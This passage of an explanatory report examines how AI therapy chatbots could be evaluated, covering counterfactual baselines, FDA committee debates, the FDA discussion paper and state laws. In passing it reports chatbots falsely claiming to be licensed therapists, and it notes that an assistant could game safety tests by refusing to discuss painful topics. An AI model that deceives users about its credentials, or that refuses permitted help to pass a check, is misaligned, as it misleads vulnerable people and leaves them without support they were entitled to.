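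Critics object that a low baseline makes poor products look acceptable. Almost anything is better than lying awake at night, so a company held only to that standard has little reason to improve its product. Committee members also worried that poorer communities would get chatbots while everyone else got human help.

Comparing a new therapy chatbot with what people would otherwise use is a hard test, because the alternative is rarely nothing and it improves over time. Someone deciding whether to pay for a therapy chatbot can already use ChatGPT, and the trial of ChatMind found little difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT.

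Comparing a chatbot with no help is misleading when the organization making the comparison also controls what help is available. If a health service closes its counselling clinic and then shows that its chatbot is better than no help, the service has created the low baseline itself. It should compare the chatbot with the clinic, or with whatever else the same money would buy.

### Who is acting as the therapist?

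Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested overseeing chatbots roughly the way professions credential clinicians. Reviewers would assess the team behind a chatbot, read transcripts or simulated sessions, and keep checking it after release.

One reason for this approach is that a therapist's duties come with the job and still apply when the patient has nowhere else to go, just as the only surgeon in a town still has to wash her hands. A more practical reason is that calling a chatbot a therapist can change the care a user would otherwise have had, because someone who believes she is already in therapy may stop looking for it.

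A high baseline can leave some people with no help, though. Suppose a chatbot provides 40% of a therapist's benefit. It would fail any sensible non-inferiority test, and if the authorities then withdrew it, people without a therapist would lose the only help they had.

The role standard limits what a company may claim, so the company could still offer the same chatbot as self-help. Supporters can say this in the standard's defense, but it also makes the standard easy to avoid. Hull told the committee that users of Ash, Slingshot's support app, see repeated notices that it can't diagnose them and that they must pair it with professional care. Makers of general-purpose assistants promise even less. The committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start of the meeting that it would not focus on broadly available AI tools, although many distressed people use them.

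The best way to close this gap is to define the role by what the assistant does. Diana Zuckerman, head of the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that the line between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The FDA has since considered a step in this direction in an August 2026 discussion paper. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency would judge how strongly an output directs someone's actions by its substance, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared.

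That is a better test than a label, but it is awkward to apply to a general-purpose assistant. An assistant that guides a man through exposure exercises for his panic attacks is acting as a therapist, but an hour later it may be helping him cook dinner.

### What must it never do?

Some participants wanted limits that apply no matter how bad the alternatives are. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminding users they are talking to a machine can't overcome their tendency to trust it, so regulators may have to restrict what such systems do. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said that children and adolescents should not use autonomous AI therapy until it has been shown to be safe and effective in adults. Zuckerman opposed selling devices for major depression over the counter. She doubted that people who avoid therapy would follow a warning to seek it.

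This position's strength is that it protects individuals regardless of the average benefit. Fixed limits are also practical because a developer can test for forbidden replies before release, without waiting for a trial.

The usual objection to strict limits is that they can prevent more help than harm. A language model may answer the same message differently each time, so no developer can guarantee that it will never give a bad reply. A literal ban on bad replies would rule out every assistant, including those that save lives. A developer could also meet the standard by making its assistant refuse to discuss anything painful.

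Both problems have reasonable solutions. The aim can be "never" even if the test allows a set number of failures across a large number of difficult conversations. The test can also count refusals as failures. Innolitics reports that, in the FDA's discussion paper, an AI device would lose marks for refusing too often and for sending everyone to the emergency department.

Much of the conflict between these positions disappears when each is matched to a particular decision. Fixed limits suit deciding whether to sell a product, and the counterfactual suits a health service deciding whether to offer it. The therapist's standard applies when someone claims to be providing therapy or is plainly providing it without saying so.

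### When some users have therapists and others have nobody

The counterfactual is simple for one person but gets complicated across a million people. In a made-up example, compared with no help, an AI assistant improves symptoms by an effect size of 0.2, talking to a friend by 0.1 and seeing a therapist by 0.5, and everyone who uses the assistant gives up the help they would otherwise have had.

| Would otherwise have had | Change with the AI | Share in a town with few services | Share in a city with many |
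|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.2 | 60% | 30% |
| A friend | +0.1 | 30% | 30% |
| A therapist | −0.3 | 10% | 40% |

The average change is the sum of each change multiplied by its share:

- Town: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.12
- City: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.03

On average, the same assistant helps users in the town and slightly harms them in the city. If the share of users who would otherwise have only a friend stays at 30%, the average effect becomes negative once more than 34% would otherwise have had a therapist. A trial against no help would show a benefit of 0.2 in both places, and a trial against therapists would show a loss of 0.3 in both. Both results would be correct, but a health service could not use either one alone to predict the assistant's average effect on its users.

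The town's average also doesn't show that a tenth of users lose 0.3 each, and these users may be the most unwell. If the town offered the assistant only to people without a therapist, the average gain among users would rise from 0.12 to 0.17.

Real shares are hard to find, and the closest are from the Verasight survey (17% no one, 53% friends and family, 22% a professional). With these figures, the average gain is only about 0.02, excluding the roughly 8% of people who fit none of these answers.

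This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that people who see a professional would stop. If they all continued and got nothing extra from the AI, the gain would be about 0.09. Even in the well-served city, the assistant would do harm on average only if more than three-quarters of the people with therapists stopped seeing them.

An assistant can also lead people to therapy. In this example, someone who moves from the assistant to a therapist gains a further 0.3, which offsets the 0.3 lost by someone who gives up a therapist for the assistant. So whether AI replaces human care matters as much as how well the AI works.

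### Does AI replace human care or lead to it?

The evidence on whether using AI makes people more or less likely to seek professional care is thin and mixed. In KFF's poll, 42% of the adults who had used AI for their mental health said they followed up with a professional, but many of them might have done so anyway. Kai's users became less likely to say they planned to seek traditional therapy, but that result covers only their intentions.

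Clinicians have also reported cases of replacement. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the FDA committee about patients whose attachments to AI tools undermined their plans to see more people. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association warned that AI could divert people from proven treatments. These are good reasons to look for the problem, but they don't show how common it is, because psychiatrists see the patients for whom AI wasn't enough and rarely meet people who felt better after using it and never came in.

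Therabot's developers are more hopeful and envision the chatbot adding to therapy. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), the psychiatrist Michael Heinz describes a patient who leaves a session with an assignment to face something she fears and can use the chatbot to guide her through it. Testing that use would require a trial of therapy plus Therabot against therapy alone, whereas the published trial compared Therabot with a waitlist.

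The most useful evidence on whether people take up human care when offered it comes from a trial of an older kind of software, a guided CBT app. UCLA Fielding's *Digital therapy may outperform referrals to campus mental health clinics* (2026) reports a randomised trial at 26 US colleges, among students with or at risk of anxiety, depression and eating disorders. Some students were offered the app and others got a referral to their campus clinic. About 74% of those offered the app started it, while only 30% of those referred had at least one therapy session or received a new prescription.

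The university describes the difference in uptake as sevenfold, but 74% is about two and a half times 30%. Seven is roughly the ratio of the odds (74 to 26, compared with 30 to 70). The two percentages also measure different actions, and opening an app takes much less effort than attending an appointment.

Even so, the trial shows that treating "a therapist" as the alternative can be misleading. Seven in ten students with a referral got neither a session nor a prescription from it. With the made-up benefits above, a referral would be worth 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 per student, and an app with a benefit of 0.2 would be worth 0.74 × 0.2, which is also about 0.15. An app less than half as good as therapy could therefore match a referral because more people use it. In the actual trial, the app did better than a referral. Students who received it were more likely than those who got a referral to report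 being free of symptoms after six weeks, six months and two years.

The researchers recruited these students between October 2019 and November 2021, before ChatGPT existed and mostly during the pandemic, which may have kept some of them away from clinics. The uptake figures also don't show whether the app replaced care that students would otherwise have sought.

A direct test would give a random half of a group access to an assistant and use appointment records to see who received human care over the next year. If 30% of the control group received care, detecting a fall to 25% would take about 1,250 people per group. Researchers can no longer keep the control group away from AI, but they could offer the other group a particular assistant and encourage them to use it. The trial should also record how ill people were, because keeping mildly stressed people out of clinics may free appointments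 for others, but keeping suicidal people away is dangerous.

### The baselines the FDA considered

The FDA asked its committee to consider a patient with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software, and whose doctor prescribes a chatbot for use at home. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee felt waitlists "may not be ideal controls", even though a waitlist seems to match this patient's realistic alternative, which is no therapy. The summary also records support for stronger comparators and for outcomes beyond the PHQ-9, such as how well people function and how often the device misses a safety problem.

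FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the staff's briefing paper, reports that trials of such products typically use a sham or active control that matches the device in everything except its therapeutic element. Researchers use these controls because people in mental health trials often improve on a placebo. A sham app should take about as much time as the real one, be about as easy to use, and have similar sounds, pictures and game features.

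A recent example is Motivista, an app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation. It is not a conversational AI. Its main trial compared it with a digital control app while patients continued their standard treatment, and the trial met its primary goal (Kuntz, 2025). The FDA cleared Motivista on 30 July 2026 (FDA, 2026).

A comparison with a sham control leaves out the benefit of attention and hope, which the patient in the FDA's case would also get, so it measures only part of what he would want to know. The FDA's choice still makes sense for a prescription product, because there is little reason to prescribe something when a simpler program provides most of its benefit.

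A good sham is also much harder to build for a chatbot than for an app like Motivista. Designers can remove the exercises from an app and leave the rest. But a chatbot that listens and asks sensible questions may be therapeutic even without any formal technique, and users will soon guess that one that does neither is the sham.

Motivista's trial compared it with a sham, but the FDA cleared it by comparing it with an older product. The FDA used the 510(k) route, which requires a new device to be "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Zuckerman told the committee that this is the wrong route for AI mental health devices and that the FDA should require randomised trials. Her concern is reasonable, because a series of devices, each cleared by comparison with an earlier one, could drift like the chain of non-inferior chatbots described earlier.

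The committee demanded more evidence as the FDA's hypothetical product became more independent. Members wanted evidence equivalent to that for supervised use before people with diagnosed depression could buy it without a prescription. They also said trials of an autonomous version may need to show that it performs as well as a version with human involvement. Few researchers have tried this useful comparison. Staff read Therabot's messages during its trial, so a sensible next step would be to test Therabot with and without that supervision. When the FDA asked about a chatbot for depressed children, the group fell silent. "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Bhatt said, according to Law360.

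### The FDA's idea of an average clinician

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, covers all of medicine and comes closest to Areán's position. A device would first take something like a board exam covering up to ten abilities, including clinical knowledge, recognising emergencies and staying within its role. Researchers would then test it in more realistic conditions, for example by running it silently alongside ordinary care, having actors play patients, or conducting a trial.

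DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the paper on what counts as good enough. A device's performance might be compared with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". If clinicians would use the device, the right comparison might involve a clinician and the device working together.

The choice between the panel and the median clinician matters a great deal because the median can be a very low standard where ordinary practice is weak, as on the US crisis network that Mishara's team monitored. A panel's consensus would set a higher standard, but many working therapists might fail it. The panel seems the better choice for judging whether an assistant recognises an emergency. Patients' recovery is a better guide than either for judging whether it relieves mild depression, because no panel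 can say what the right reply would have been.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, because early trials are expensive and test a version that soon goes out of date. Abrams had already argued the opposite at the committee meeting, saying that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates their problems later, and that a company can use an approval to protect itself when someone is hurt.

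Rare harms will show up only after release, no matter how careful the trial is. But monitoring protects future users only after current ones have been harmed, so it can't replace testing for failures that a developer could find before release.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA describes its discussion paper as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and *GenAI*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, reports more than 500 of them. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy may be months or years away, and notes that the paper doesn't settle which AI functions count as medical devices. Moen's *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (2026) found that, at the end of September, the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI devices included no generative AI product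 for a mental health condition. So no generative AI therapy chatbot has yet had to meet any of these baselines to get onto that list, and general-purpose assistants may never have to.

### Licences in Illinois and referrals in California

States have moved faster than the FDA, and their laws mostly don't require a comparison. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes that Illinois was among the states that had acted before the committee met. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make therapeutic decisions on its own.

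This is the role standard in its strictest form. Even if a chatbot outperformed therapists in a flawless trial, a company couldn't offer it as therapy in Illinois because it would have no licence. The rule does address a real deception, since two academics told the FDA committee that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and someone in Chicago can still tell a general-purpose assistant about her panic attacks every night.

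California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is closer to an absolute standard. Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law defines companion chatbots by what they can do, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations, so it is harder for a company to escape the law by avoiding the word "therapy".

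An operator without such a protocol breaks the law even if its users fare better than other operators' users. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Most people who see a crisis line's number don't call it, so this count doesn't show whether the referrals led to help. Counting the people who reached a counsellor would be more informative, but operators would need the crisis lines' cooperation and a way to protect callers' privacy.

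### Matching the comparison to the claim

"It helps" means that people do better with the assistant than they would have done without it, so the control group should be free to do what it would ordinarily do, including use ChatGPT. Researchers should record what people in that group actually used, and report results separately for people who had a therapist, only friends, or nobody. A health service could then apply those results to its own population. This is expensive, because each subgroup needs enough people to give a reliable answer. A company that wants to claim that its particular techniques work also needs a comparison with a sham chatbot that lacks them.

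The claim that an AI assistant replaces a therapist needs a comparison with therapists working as they normally would, plus an untreated group to confirm that the therapy worked. The claim should extend only to the kinds of patients in the trial, who may not include people at risk of suicide.

Whether an assistant is safe to keep available depends partly on what would happen without it. Developers should test it against fixed limits before release, but afterwards someone has to check whether people with access fare worse than similar people without it. A company could release a new assistant to regions in random order and compare emergency visits and crisis contacts between regions that have it and regions still waiting. This comparison is no longer possible once the assistant is available everywhere.

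A chatbot claimed to be "safer than the last version" should be compared with both that version and its original baseline. In the FDA's discussion paper, a changed device would repeat the tests it took before its first release. Keeping that baseline prevents a string of small declines from adding up unnoticed. It also helps when someone other than the chatbot's maker makes the change, for example when the company behind the underlying model updates it.

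| Claim | Comparator | Outcome | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Helps" | Whatever users would otherwise have had, including other AI | Symptoms and daily functioning after several months | Randomised superiority trial that records what the control group used |
| "Its techniques work" | A sham chatbot with similar time and attention | The same | Randomised superiority trial in which users don't know which chatbot they have |
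| "Replaces a therapist" | Therapists working as they normally would, plus an untreated group | Symptoms, functioning, dropout and missed warning signs | Three-group non-inferiority trial with the margin set in advance |
| "Safe to leave available" | Fixed limits before release, then similar people without access | Dangerous replies and needless refusals, then crises and use of human care | Simulated conversations, then release in random order with long-term monitoring |
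| "Safer than the last version" | The previous version and the original baseline | The same failures, plus helpfulness to people in distress | New test conversations for every version, then a random split of users |
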